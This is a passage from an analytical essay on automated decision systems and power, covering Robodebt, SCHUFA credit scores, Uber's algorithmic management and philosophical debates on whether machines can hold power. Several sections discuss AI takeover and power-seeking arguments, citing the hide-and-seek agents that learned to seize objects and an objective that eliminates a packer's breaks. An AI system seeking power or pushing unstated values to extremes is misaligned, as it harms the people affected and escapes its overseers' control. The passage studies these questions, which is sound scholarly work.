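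| **Is there a usable override?** | Users can set limits, and many do when offered a good tool | Users can leave or sometimes switch the ranking off, but earlier effects may remain; the company can change the weights | Users can ignore it or stop, though vulnerable people may find this hard; the company can retrain or withdraw it |
| **Who sets its goal?** | Users in part, and the companies that profit from their attention | The company, through the weights | The company in training, and whoever writes the instructions; users set the immediate task |

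Leaving a platform protects only the user who leaves. If a feed shifts enough votes to change who governs, people who have never opened it will live under that government too, and they can't opt out any more than the residents of Leonia could opt out of the commuter traffic.

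## Who decides when an official or manager follows the computer?

A feed may influence voters, but they still decide how to vote. In benefit offices, banks and taxi firms, a program's output can settle a case even though the formal decision belongs to a person. An official with two minutes per case and only the information on the screen will probably approve whatever the program proposes. The program then has *de facto control*, meaning that it determines what happens in practice, whoever has the formal right to decide. Judges and public inquiries have had to work out who really decided in cases about welfare debts, credit scores and the dismissal of drivers.

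### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process that became known as Robodebt to look for overpaid benefits. By law, each payment depended on what the recipient earned in that fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The program divided each total evenly over the fortnights it covered, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

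Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefit in the second half. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefit. Averaging assigns her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. To see how large the false debt is, take an invented benefit of $600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. With earnings of *y* dollars, where *y* is at least 200, her entitlement is

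E(y) = 600 − 0.5(y − 200)

or zero if that comes out negative. At $1,000 a fortnight she would be entitled to only $200, so the program treats $400 of each payment as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights that makes $5,200, and the scheme could add a penalty of 10 per cent, for a total of $5,720. She owes nothing.

If she had instead earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, the debt would be real. Her annual total is $26,000 in both cases, so no calculation from that total alone can distinguish them. An expert whom the later inquiry consulted explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits people with stable earnings all year, but many benefit recipients' earnings vary. Averaging is especially likely to misstate students' earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

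For years before Robodebt, officials matched tax records against benefit records, but they used a mismatch only as a reason to look at a file. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the official inquiry's overview, describes how compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for exact dates and payments. Under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the tax figure, and from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. Reviewing that many cases the old way would have taken roughly 52 times as much staff time, and the expected savings depended on not doing that work.

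Recipients could in theory override the calculation by supplying payslips. But the scheme reached back about five years, while the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Letters went to old addresses, and staff left the compliance division's telephone number off them so that people would respond online. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. If someone didn't respond, the program averaged their income. It also averaged the income of people who logged on and confirmed their annual total, even if the total was accurate, and nobody had warned them that this would happen. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online process had debts based on averaging.

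### The legal outcome and who was responsible

In November 2019, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared in a test case that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The minister announced that the practice would stop, and the government later refunded or cancelled the debts. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful claims at no less than $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, of which the government had collected about $751 million. A 2021 settlement paid victims about $112 million. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, worth up to $548.5 million including costs. It covers some bereaved relatives, because many documented deaths are connected with the debts.

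The second settlement includes a claim of *misfeasance in public office*, which requires proof that an official knew or did not care that an act was unlawful and that it would probably hurt someone. The parties settled before trial, so no court has found any official liable. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* tells claimants to expect the first fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027.

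Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), traced the decisions to named people. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". Morrison completely rejected this finding, according to The Conversation. Holmes also criticised Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department that ran the scheme. In her conclusion, she blamed "venality, incompetence and cowardice" (quoted in van Rijswijk and Crofts, 2023).

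Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and then reported that it followed the law. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It did not send either official's case to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Its investigators looked only at particular events and only for corruption, so someone they cleared may still have failed in the way Holmes described.

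### When a score is the decision

In Germany the dispute was about which of two companies had decided to refuse a loan. SCHUFA, the country's largest credit information agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A bank received the score of a woman known in court papers as OQ and then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

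Her case depended on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and national law. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank decided. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

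The judges relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They also wanted to close a gap in people's right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions about them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask only the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' warning that companies could then circumvent Article 22 by splitting a decision between them.

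The ruling is in effect a legal test of de facto control, since it depends on what determines the outcome rather than on who signs the decision. The test is inexact because, according to Mondaq, lenders still need to know what "draws strongly" means in practice. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions can also mislead, because it doesn't show how many decisions the scores changed. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, which is "almost all" of them. If loan officers who had never seen the scores would have refused 90 of them anyway, the scores made a difference to about seven people. If the officers would have refused only 40, the same 97 refusals mean the scores made a difference to 57.

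*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, proposes a measure that separates these cases. *Algorithmic sensitivity* is whether a different score would have changed the decision about the same person. It does not show whether the score or the human was right. A loan applicant could hardly prove that one bank's officers would have decided differently with a different score, which may be a good reason for courts to accept the cruder evidence of refusal rates.

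Courts have since applied the ruling beyond lending. Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, which counsellors at the public employment service were meant to use in deciding how much help to offer. The court held that the estimate would count as an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did, and sent the case back to establish whether it did. In February 2025 the EU court ruled that an Austrian customer, refused a mobile phone contract of ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. A formula alone would not be enough, and a company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the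 company's. OQ's case went back to Wiesbaden, where, Michalsons reports, the judges had to decide whether a German exemption permitted the scoring.

### Work under an algorithm

On platforms such as Uber, a program does much of a shift supervisor's work. It offers each job to a worker, calculates the price, averages customers' ratings and checks for signs of fraud. Workers whose ratings fall too low, or whose behaviour looks suspicious, can lose access to the app, which amounts to dismissal.

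Uber assigns rides by *batched matching*. The program collects requests for a short time and then matches them to drivers as a group, rather than sending each passenger the nearest driver. Suppose driver A is two minutes from the first passenger and three from the second, while driver B is four minutes from the first and nine from the second. If A takes the first passenger and B the second, the trips total 11 minutes. If they swap, the total is seven. The passengers wait less on average, but A makes a longer unpaid trip. Uber's engineers chose which quantity the program minimises, and no manager has considered whether this match is fair to A.

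Drivers from Britain and Portugal challenged Uber and a rival, Ola, in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the automated decisions the court identified included assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud. The drivers could therefore ask for the logic behind these decisions and for a meaningful human review.

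Uber had argued that its staff already reviewed suspected fraud before anyone lost an account. The lower court accepted this, but the appeal judges found the reviews not much more than "a purely symbolic act", a phrase quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose lawyers assisted the drivers. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October a court found Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

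The Amsterdam judges had to apply a general data protection law to employment. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with the problem directly:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.
- Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.
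- Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. They can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
- At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems affect individual workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

Programs may still assign jobs and set pay, subject to these rights. The directive also creates a presumption that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, but leaves the conditions to member states, as *A window of opportunity at risk* points out.

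The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) called their progress slow. The Czech bill was due to take effect a month after the deadline, and the German government was still drafting its own in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Delay matters because a directive places duties on states, so a driver cannot normally enforce it directly against a private company. Once the deadline has passed, judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. But in a country that has not yet put the rules into law, a driver may still have to rely on the GDPR, as the Amsterdam drivers did.

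### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

These laws rely on a person with time and authority to correct a program's mistakes. The evidence that people do so is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges in one experiment followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, while several other studies found that people often overrode such tools. In a 2019 laboratory study, participants who saw a program's advice changed their own prediction in only 7 per cent of cases. People can evidently agree with a program often even when its advice rarely changes their predictions.

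Human overrides do not always improve decisions. In a study of American bail decisions, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. *Man and machine* also describes a study of sentencing in which a defendant's age, employment and race all predicted whether judges departed from the program's advice.

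Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong cases. In an online experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, participants who could adjust a program's predictions were less likely to do so when the predictions were least accurate. Participants were also more willing to use the program if they could adjust its predictions. A right of review can thus make people more willing to use a system without making it more accurate.

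Reviewers do better when they know something the program doesn't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, social workers who take calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. The workers could check the score against what they had heard from the caller and the family's records, which a reviewer who sees only the program's output can't do.

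Workload matters too. A manager with 200 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two and a quarter minutes for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that review turns into rubber-stamping under such pressure, and recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the program's. They should also have to give reasons when they agree, not only when they disagree. At present, reviewers usually have to write an explanation only if they disagree, which gives a tired reviewer a reason to agree.

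### Did the program hold the power?

On one reading, the programs in these cases held power over people. Robodebt produced debts that no official had examined, and both staff and recipients treated them as real. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* observes that many people recognised the scheme's flaws but failed to challenge its outputs, and suggests that they trusted the program partly because they were uncomfortable with uncertainty. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Holmes as calling "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm.

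On the other reading, institutions exercised the power through programs that made it harder to see who was responsible. Nataliya Ilyushina, in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, says that people failed to judge what the machine could do, and "it is not the machine that failed". The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients had no particular decision or official to dispute. (Whether an institution can dominate people through a system that has no will of its own is a question for the theory of power.)

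Robodebt fits the second reading much better. The averaging program was only an instrument by Lazar's test, because it applied a fixed rule and a minister ended the practice with an announcement. The government had kept it going for years after the first legal warnings, but that is evidence about the government rather than the program. Uber's case is less clear, because a fraud score may depend on patterns that no employee chose or could explain. Still, Uber decided how suspicious a score had to be before a driver lost their account, and how much its reviewers would do.

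The first reading gets something right about individual cases. SCHUFA designed the formula and the bank decided how much weight to give the score, but possibly nobody at either company thought about OQ herself. The program settled her application in the sense that a different score would probably have led to a different answer. It had de facto control over that one outcome, even if the two companies had all the power over the rule. Someone who asks only who decided her case may find no one and conclude too quickly that nobody is responsible.

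### The four questions

| | Robodebt | Credit score | Platform management |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How large is its effect?** | False or unproven debts, often of thousands of dollars, for about 433,000 people | Often decides whether someone can borrow or get a phone contract | Affects a worker's jobs and pay, and can end the work altogether |
| **Does it select among options?** | No; it divides a total and applies a fixed rule | Barely; it calculates a number, which the lender turns into a yes or no | Yes, among workers, jobs and prices |
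| **Is there a usable override?** | For ministers, yes; for recipients, only with payslips they often no longer had | Lenders can ignore a score; applicants can demand an explanation | Managers can reinstate a worker; workers may need a court to get a real review |
| **Who sets its goal?** | Ministers and senior officials, who wanted savings | The scoring agency, for lenders who want to avoid bad debts | The platform company |

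Appeals also differ from overrides in scope. Tribunal members set aside a number of Robodebts because averaging income could not prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Holmes recommended that the tribunal publish them, that independent experts be able to examine the rules behind automated decisions, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. Even a successful appeal may not change the outcome if the reviewer has no authority to make a new decision. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) claims that under a newer Australian system, reviewers can only order another assessment, after which the program decides again.

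## Does holding power require a mind?

The program behind Robodebt applied a fixed rule, and a minister could end it with an announcement, so the government fairly clearly held the power. Who holds power is less clear when a program's behaviour comes from training and its owners cannot predict it. Some philosophers would still name a person or an institution, because they think a computer has no mind and so no aims of its own. Their opponents reply that a machine's effects on people do not depend on what goes on inside it. Both sides use "mind" for several properties, and something can have one of them without the others.

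### Four properties

*Sentience* is the capacity for felt experience, such as pain or pleasure. *Intentional states* are states that are about something, chiefly beliefs and desires. *Goal-directed behaviour* adjusts to circumstances in a way that tends to bring about a particular result. *Moral responsibility* is what makes it fair to blame someone for what they did.

A mouse probably feels pain and certainly looks for food, but nobody holds it morally responsible for what it eats. A guided missile changes course when its target turns, though it presumably feels nothing.

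In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List says an *intentional agent* must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. To be responsible, an agent must also be able to judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement, have the information it needs to do so, and have control over its choice. List does not include feelings among the conditions for either agency or responsibility.

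### Searle's argument

In 2014 the American philosopher John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy them. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from a research institute that works on AI risk, quotes the main passages. Searle's argument has three premises:

1. A computer could set out on its own to destroy people only if it had a real motive.
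2. Real motives require consciousness.
3. Computers are not conscious. Engineers design them to behave as if they had a psychology, but they have none.

He concluded that computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger. The same reasoning would apply to computers that set out to rule.

The third premise relies on a distinction that Ned O'Gorman explains in The Hedgehog Review (2014). Mountains exist whatever anybody thinks of them, but money exists only because people treat certain things as money. Searle thought that computation in a machine is like money, because the electrical changes in a chip count as arithmetic only for people who interpret them that way. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, he said the same about the information in books and temperature gauges. On this view, a computer has goals only because its users interpret it as having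 them.

Searle left open the possibility that a machine could be conscious. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, but an artificial heart does. Similarly, he allowed that people might one day build an artificial brain that reproduces what a real one does, and his argument would not apply to such a machine.

Searle also anticipated the objection that only behaviour matters. He agreed that behaviour is enough for flying a plane or winning at chess, but argued that people who fear a malicious superintelligence fear its motive, so the motive has to be real. He accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone the robots recognised as human. According to Peter Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle thought the remaining danger was that people would misuse computers, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

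### Effects without consciousness

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) disagreed with Searle, arguing that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour and that whether it is conscious is irrelevant. He pointed out that Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thought the cars wanted to hurt pedestrians. He expected far greater danger from computers that ran the whole economy and kept everyone company.

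Bostrom had not assumed malice either. MIRI points to a footnote in his book where he calls the question of whether a machine could have "true intentionality" irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worries about machines that make very good decisions for an objective that leaves out something people value. If the objective depends on only some of the things a machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program divides a packer's ten-hour shift into w hours of work and r hours of rest, and its score is the number of parcels packed at 20 an hour:

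P = 20w, where w + r = 10

The score is highest when w is 10 and r is 0. The program eliminates the packer's breaks without any hostility toward her, because the score does not include rest.

Searle's first premise is true or doubtful depending on what "set out" means. If it means acting from felt hatred, computers cannot do it without consciousness, but Bostrom never predicted that they would. If it means following a plan in which people are obstacles, a machine may need no more consciousness than Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle denied that Deep Blue really played chess, since it did not know that it was playing, but it still won the match. Classing a computer's goals with money does not help Searle either, because money has real effects even though it depends on people's attitudes. A person can lose her home for lack of it.

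These replies show that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, but not that it can hold power, because having an effect on people is not enough for that. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a man who takes out his wallet to give to a beggar and attracts a thief. The man helped to cause the robbery, but it was hardly an exercise of his power. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million, yet it would be odd to say that the code had power over the firm. The further requirement for holding power might be having goals, having beliefs and desires, or caring about the outcome.

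### Must a machine "give a damn"?

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that computers do not "give a damn". Bales considers how this might block the argument for AI takeover, and credits the objection to a referee. The argument assumes that some AI systems will be goal-driven. According to the objection, a system can have a goal only if it cares how things turn out, and only something with a body and a place in a social world can care. If AI systems can have neither, they cannot be goal-driven and will not seek power.

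The cognitive scientist Anthony Chemero (2023) makes a related case in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*. Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots. Chemero thinks a science of cognition has to start from people as social animals with bodies. "Things matter to us," he told the University of Cincinnati (2023), where he works, adding that people are committed to their own survival. Unlike a person, who might lose her house, a chatbot loses nothing by misjudging a negotiation.

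Bales thinks this should make people somewhat less confident that AI will seek power, but he doubts it is decisive. Chemero allows that engineers might build future models that do give a damn. Bales adds that the takeover argument requires only that a system select actions because they promote a goal, which it may be able to do without caring in Haugeland's sense.

A 2020 experiment described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives his second reply some support. Researchers trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and gave them points only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to get over the barriers with ramps. The agents got no points for controlling objects, but learned to do it because it helped them score. They presumably did not care about winning. Still, this was a small artificial world with a scoring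 rule written by people, and Haugeland's followers could say that the only real goal in it was the researchers'.

Perhaps people keep working towards an aim for years, through changes nobody planned for, because they care about it. If so, systems that care about nothing might do well in a game but fail to keep pursuing an aim in an economy. This is a claim about performance, so experiments could support or refute it. Researchers who work on power-seeking treat the question as open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls it far from obvious that a sufficiently capable AI must have goals and beliefs. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many takeover arguments assume agents that have goals and optimise for them, and that critics can challenge this assumption.

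### Can anything but an agent dominate?

Political theorists disagree about whether people can suffer *domination*, meaning subjection to unconstrained or illegitimate power, when no agent holds that power over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) surveys the dispute. Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, and that an agent must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. In Lovett's words, "to be dominated is to have a master." A slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he liked.

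On this view, a program without beliefs and desires does not dominate anyone, but an institution can dominate people through it. For example, a platform that may close a driver's account for any reason dominates her from her first day, even before its fraud program has flagged anyone. An outside check, such as a tribunal whose orders the company has to obey, would end this domination, but accurate scores and considerate managers would not.

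Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan think that laws, norms and customs can themselves dominate people. Gädeke asks whether a mugger dominates his victim. Suppose the mugger has just escaped from slavery and the victim is an elderly slaveholder. The mugger can do as he likes for a few minutes, but the law still treats him as property, and he is the one who is dominated. William Clare Roberts finds a different theory of impersonal domination in Karl Marx, in which market forces dominate producers, who must make whatever is most profitable or lose their business to someone who does.

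The encyclopedia's example from automation comes from the economist Yanis Varoufakis. In some warehouses, programs assign work, generate performance standards, and cut the hours of workers who fall short or dismiss them. The workers usually have no way to contest this, and their situation resembles having a master, although there isn't one.

Pettit and Lovett's followers would answer that the warehouse company is the master and the program is its means. Hasan calls this the facilitation view because it treats social structures as helping agents dominate. He objects that it makes a tyrant essentially the same as a bandit, since both can force people to obey and differ only in their means.

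The facilitation view seems right for a single warehouse, because the company could change the standards or give the job back to a supervisor. It explains less if every warehouse in the region runs a similar program. A worker who has not yet taken a job has no master, but she knows she will have one in any job open to her, and no single company could change that. The complaint is then about how the whole labour market is organised.

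Even so, neither theory implies that the machines are in charge. Pettit and Lovett attribute the domination to the company, and the structural theorists attribute it to the laws and customs that leave workers without a voice. A structural theorist can agree with Dyson that no one is in control and still deny that the programs are in control.

### Companies as agents

Pettit treats companies and states as agents that can dominate, even though a company has no nervous system. He needs an account of which groups count as agents because of what Keith Dowding calls the coalition problem. For anything a person might do, some set of other people could band together and stop her. If that possibility were enough for domination, everyone would always be dominated. Pettit and List therefore count only groups that have organised themselves to act on shared beliefs and intentions. A class of students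 could drive out their professor if they all chose to, but they do not dominate him unless they have arranged to act together.

List argues that such group agents are real rather than a manner of speaking. Economists treat firms as agents with goals, and could not explain what firms do nearly as well otherwise. If explaining how something behaves requires attributing a property to it, that is a provisional reason to think it really has that property. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not a group agent, because treating them as one does not help explain what they do.

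A company can even make a decision that differs from the judgement of everyone who took part in it. Suppose three directors must decide whether to launch a product. They agree to launch if it is safe, lawful and profitable, and to settle each point by majority vote.

| | Safe? | Lawful? | Profitable? | Should the company launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
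| **Director C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Company** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so the company launches a product even though all three directors think it should not. List and Pettit have proved general results showing that a group's attitudes need not match its members' attitudes on each point.

List (2016) argued tentatively in *What is it like to be a group agent?* that group agents have no conscious experience of their own. If he is right, and if companies hold power, as Amazon seems to over its suppliers, then something can hold power without being sentient.

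Searle could answer that every vote in the table came from a conscious person, so perhaps a company borrows its beliefs and desires from its members, while a computer has nobody to borrow from. List accepts this difference but thinks it doesn't matter in principle, because different materials can realise the same kind of agency. He describes group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. His argument will not persuade someone who thinks that beliefs and desires have to come from a conscious mind. Companies show that a power-holder need not feel anything itself, but not that a system with no feeling parts could hold power.

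### Power without action

Pettit's idle slaveholder has power that he does not use. Abizadeh goes further and argues that people can get what they want through their power without acting. For example, a mafia godfather's men guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. It would be strange to think him less powerful than a boss who has to give orders. Abizadeh calls the godfather's kind of power *elicitory power*. When it comes from a person's position in society, as when others defer to a man because he is a man, Abizadeh calls it structural power. This power belongs to the people in those positions, and he distinguishes it from any power that the structures themselves might have.

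For power of either kind, Abizadeh separates having it from using it. A person has power over an outcome if it would happen if she favoured it, and she has successfully used that power only if she did favour it. The man with the wallet had power over the robbery, since an undercover police officer who wanted to catch the thief could have shown the same wallet to provoke it on purpose. He did not use that power, because he did not want to be robbed. John Stuart Mill had power over his wife because he would have got his way if he had wanted to, even though he deplored the Victorian marriage law that gave him that power.

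The owner of a social network may have elicitory power over its feed. If engineers adjust the ranking to suit what they believe the owner thinks, the owner shapes what millions of people read without giving an instruction. Abizadeh's account is harder to apply to the feed itself, because he restricts power to intentional agents, and an outcome can be welcome only to something capable of favouring it. People who defer to a chatbot give it elicitory power only if it has preferences that their deference serves. Otherwise the chatbot is more like a horoscope, which may determine how people live without having any power over them.

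### Tools and learning systems

Lazar treats a program that follows written rules as a tool, but accepts that a learning system beyond its operators' effective control may hold power itself, whether or not it is sentient. He expects this view to become less controversial as machine learning advances.

The distinction between written rules and learning is less sharp than it looks. Engineers wrote the search procedure that Deep Blue used to choose its moves, but it still played moves they could not foresee. A spam filter learns from examples but does not rule its users. Learning matters mainly because it can leave owners unable to predict or correct what a system does, but a system can also be unpredictable for other reasons.

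A system can also escape its owners' control without gaining control of anything. Knight Capital's staff had lost control of their program for those 45 minutes, but the program was not steering the firm toward any result. Lazar's condition that a power-holder could have acted differently has to exclude such cases. It does so only if acting differently means selecting among actions for the sake of some result, which is close to List's idea of an agent.

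Whether a company has effective control also depends on the outcome in question. If X did not intend the shift to the right that Gauthier and colleagues measured, it lacked control over that shift, and on Lazar's account the feed could have held the power instead. But the feed did not select posts for their effect on opinion, so in that case it would have influenced opinion without either X or the feed exercising power.

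### Three cases

Three examples of automated systems are a fixed-time traffic signal, a learned feed such as X's, and an AI agent. A supermarket chain might, for instance, give an agent a budget and tell it to keep the shelves full as cheaply as possible. The agent would write to suppliers, bargain with them and make a new plan when a delivery failed. If it stopped buying from a dairy farmer who sells nearly all her milk to the chain, the staff could reverse the decision, but they might not notice for months because the agent places thousands of orders a day.

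Few of these writers discuss such cases directly, but their accounts imply the following about who or what holds the power.

| | Fixed-time signal | Learned feed | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Searle** | The city | The company | The chain |
| **Pettit and Lovett** | The city | The company | The chain; also the program, if it acts on beliefs and desires |
| **Gädeke and Hasan** | The city, under traffic law | The company, and any norms that deny some users an equal voice | The chain, and the rules that leave small suppliers without standing |
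| **List** | The city | The company; the feed is probably an advanced tool | The chain and quite possibly the program, as separate agents |
| **Abizadeh** | The city | The company, for outcomes it would favour | The chain; also the program, if it can favour an outcome |
| **Lazar** | The city | Perhaps the feed, where the company lacks effective control | Perhaps the program, on the same condition |

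The accounts agree about the signal, and only Lazar's gives the feed much chance of holding power itself. They differ on the AI agent. The agent keeps a record of stock, has a target and acts on both, so it seems to meet List's three conditions. Searle would say the record and the target are a belief and a desire only to people who interpret them that way. Pettit and Lovett's definition refers to beliefs and desires but leaves open whether a program's records and targets qualify.

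Whether the program is sentient makes no difference to the farmer. If a scientist proved that it had feelings, the farmer would still have lost the contract and would have the same options. MIRI remarks that discovering that a machine is conscious would mainly give people a reason to consider its welfare. Whether the program has a goal does matter to the farmer. If it buys milk to keep costs down, she can win the contract back by offering a lower price. If it only repeats last year's orders with her name deleted, no offer will help, and she has to find a person who can change the list.

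A program that held power might still be unfit to bear blame. List thought in 2021 that existing systems were far from being able to judge right and wrong, though he saw no reason why future ones could not. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if either the systems can bear responsibility or a person or company takes it on in full. Where neither is realistic, he suggests making owners liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault. The supermarket could not then defend itself by saying that the program had dropped the farmer on its own.

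## How do automated systems differ from weather, disease and markets?

Something can have a large effect on people without having power over them. A drought could cost the dairy farmer as much as losing the supermarket's contract, but few people would say that the drought had power over her. Weather and disease have shaped human life far more than any computer has. Farmers across South Asia sow when the monsoon arrives, and the plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed perhaps a third to a half of the population within about five years. An epidemic ranks above any feed or credit score on Lazar's measures of degree, scope and concentration.

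A critic of Dyson could argue from this that computers don't rule anyone, because a large effect isn't enough for power and computers have nothing more. Dyson's defenders could reply that computers do have something more, if they can find a difference between computers and the weather that matters to power. This would be a better reply than saying that the weather also rules people, on the grounds that farmers speak of being at its mercy. Computers would then rule people only in the sense that rain does, which is much less than Dyson seems to mean.

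### Dependence on things and on people

Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished two kinds of dependence in *Emile* (1762), his book about the education of an imaginary boy. He thought dependence on things, which comes from nature, does no harm to freedom, while dependence on people, which comes from society, corrupts both master and slave. Rousseau describes children who play in the snow until they can hardly move their fingers, even though they could go in and warm themselves. If an adult forced them indoors, he says, they would mind the order a hundred times more than the cold. He therefore advises a tutor to check a child's unreasonable wishes with physical obstacles instead of commands.

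The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that weather and disease dominate people only metaphorically, because to complain of domination is to complain about other people. It adds that societies often make natural dangers much worse. Rousseau made that point about the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, when he wrote to Voltaire that nature had not crowded 20,000 houses of six or seven storeys there.

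Machines are hard to place in Rousseau's scheme, because they are things that people make and use. One passage in *Emile* suggests that an inflexible machine might be better than a human official. Rousseau writes that if no human power could break a nation's laws, dependence on people would become dependence on things, and citizens would have the advantages of both nature and society. A simple traffic signal comes close to this, because it stops a mayor for as long as a courier and nobody can bribe it.

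Robodebt applied one formula to everyone too, but its victims still depended on people. Rousseau wanted the inflexible rule to be a law that expressed the whole community's will, whereas income averaging had no legal basis and a minister could end it. Rousseau also shows, perhaps unintentionally, how someone can disguise dependence on people as dependence on things. He tells the tutor to let the boy believe he is his own master, while secretly arranging everything around him so that he meets only physical obstacles. Someone who sees only a program's output may likewise depend on people without knowing it.

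### Red lights and rain clouds

H. L. A. Hart contrasts a red light with a rain cloud in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). The contrast depends on whether people accept a rule, not on whether they can predict what will happen.

The same chapter distinguishes being *obliged* to do something from having an *obligation* to do it. A man who hands his money to a gunman for fear of something worse is obliged to do so, but he has no obligation to. A man called up for military service has an obligation to report even if he has bribed the police and the court and so has no punishment to fear. By this distinction, a storm can oblige a captain to stay in port, but she has no obligation to the storm.

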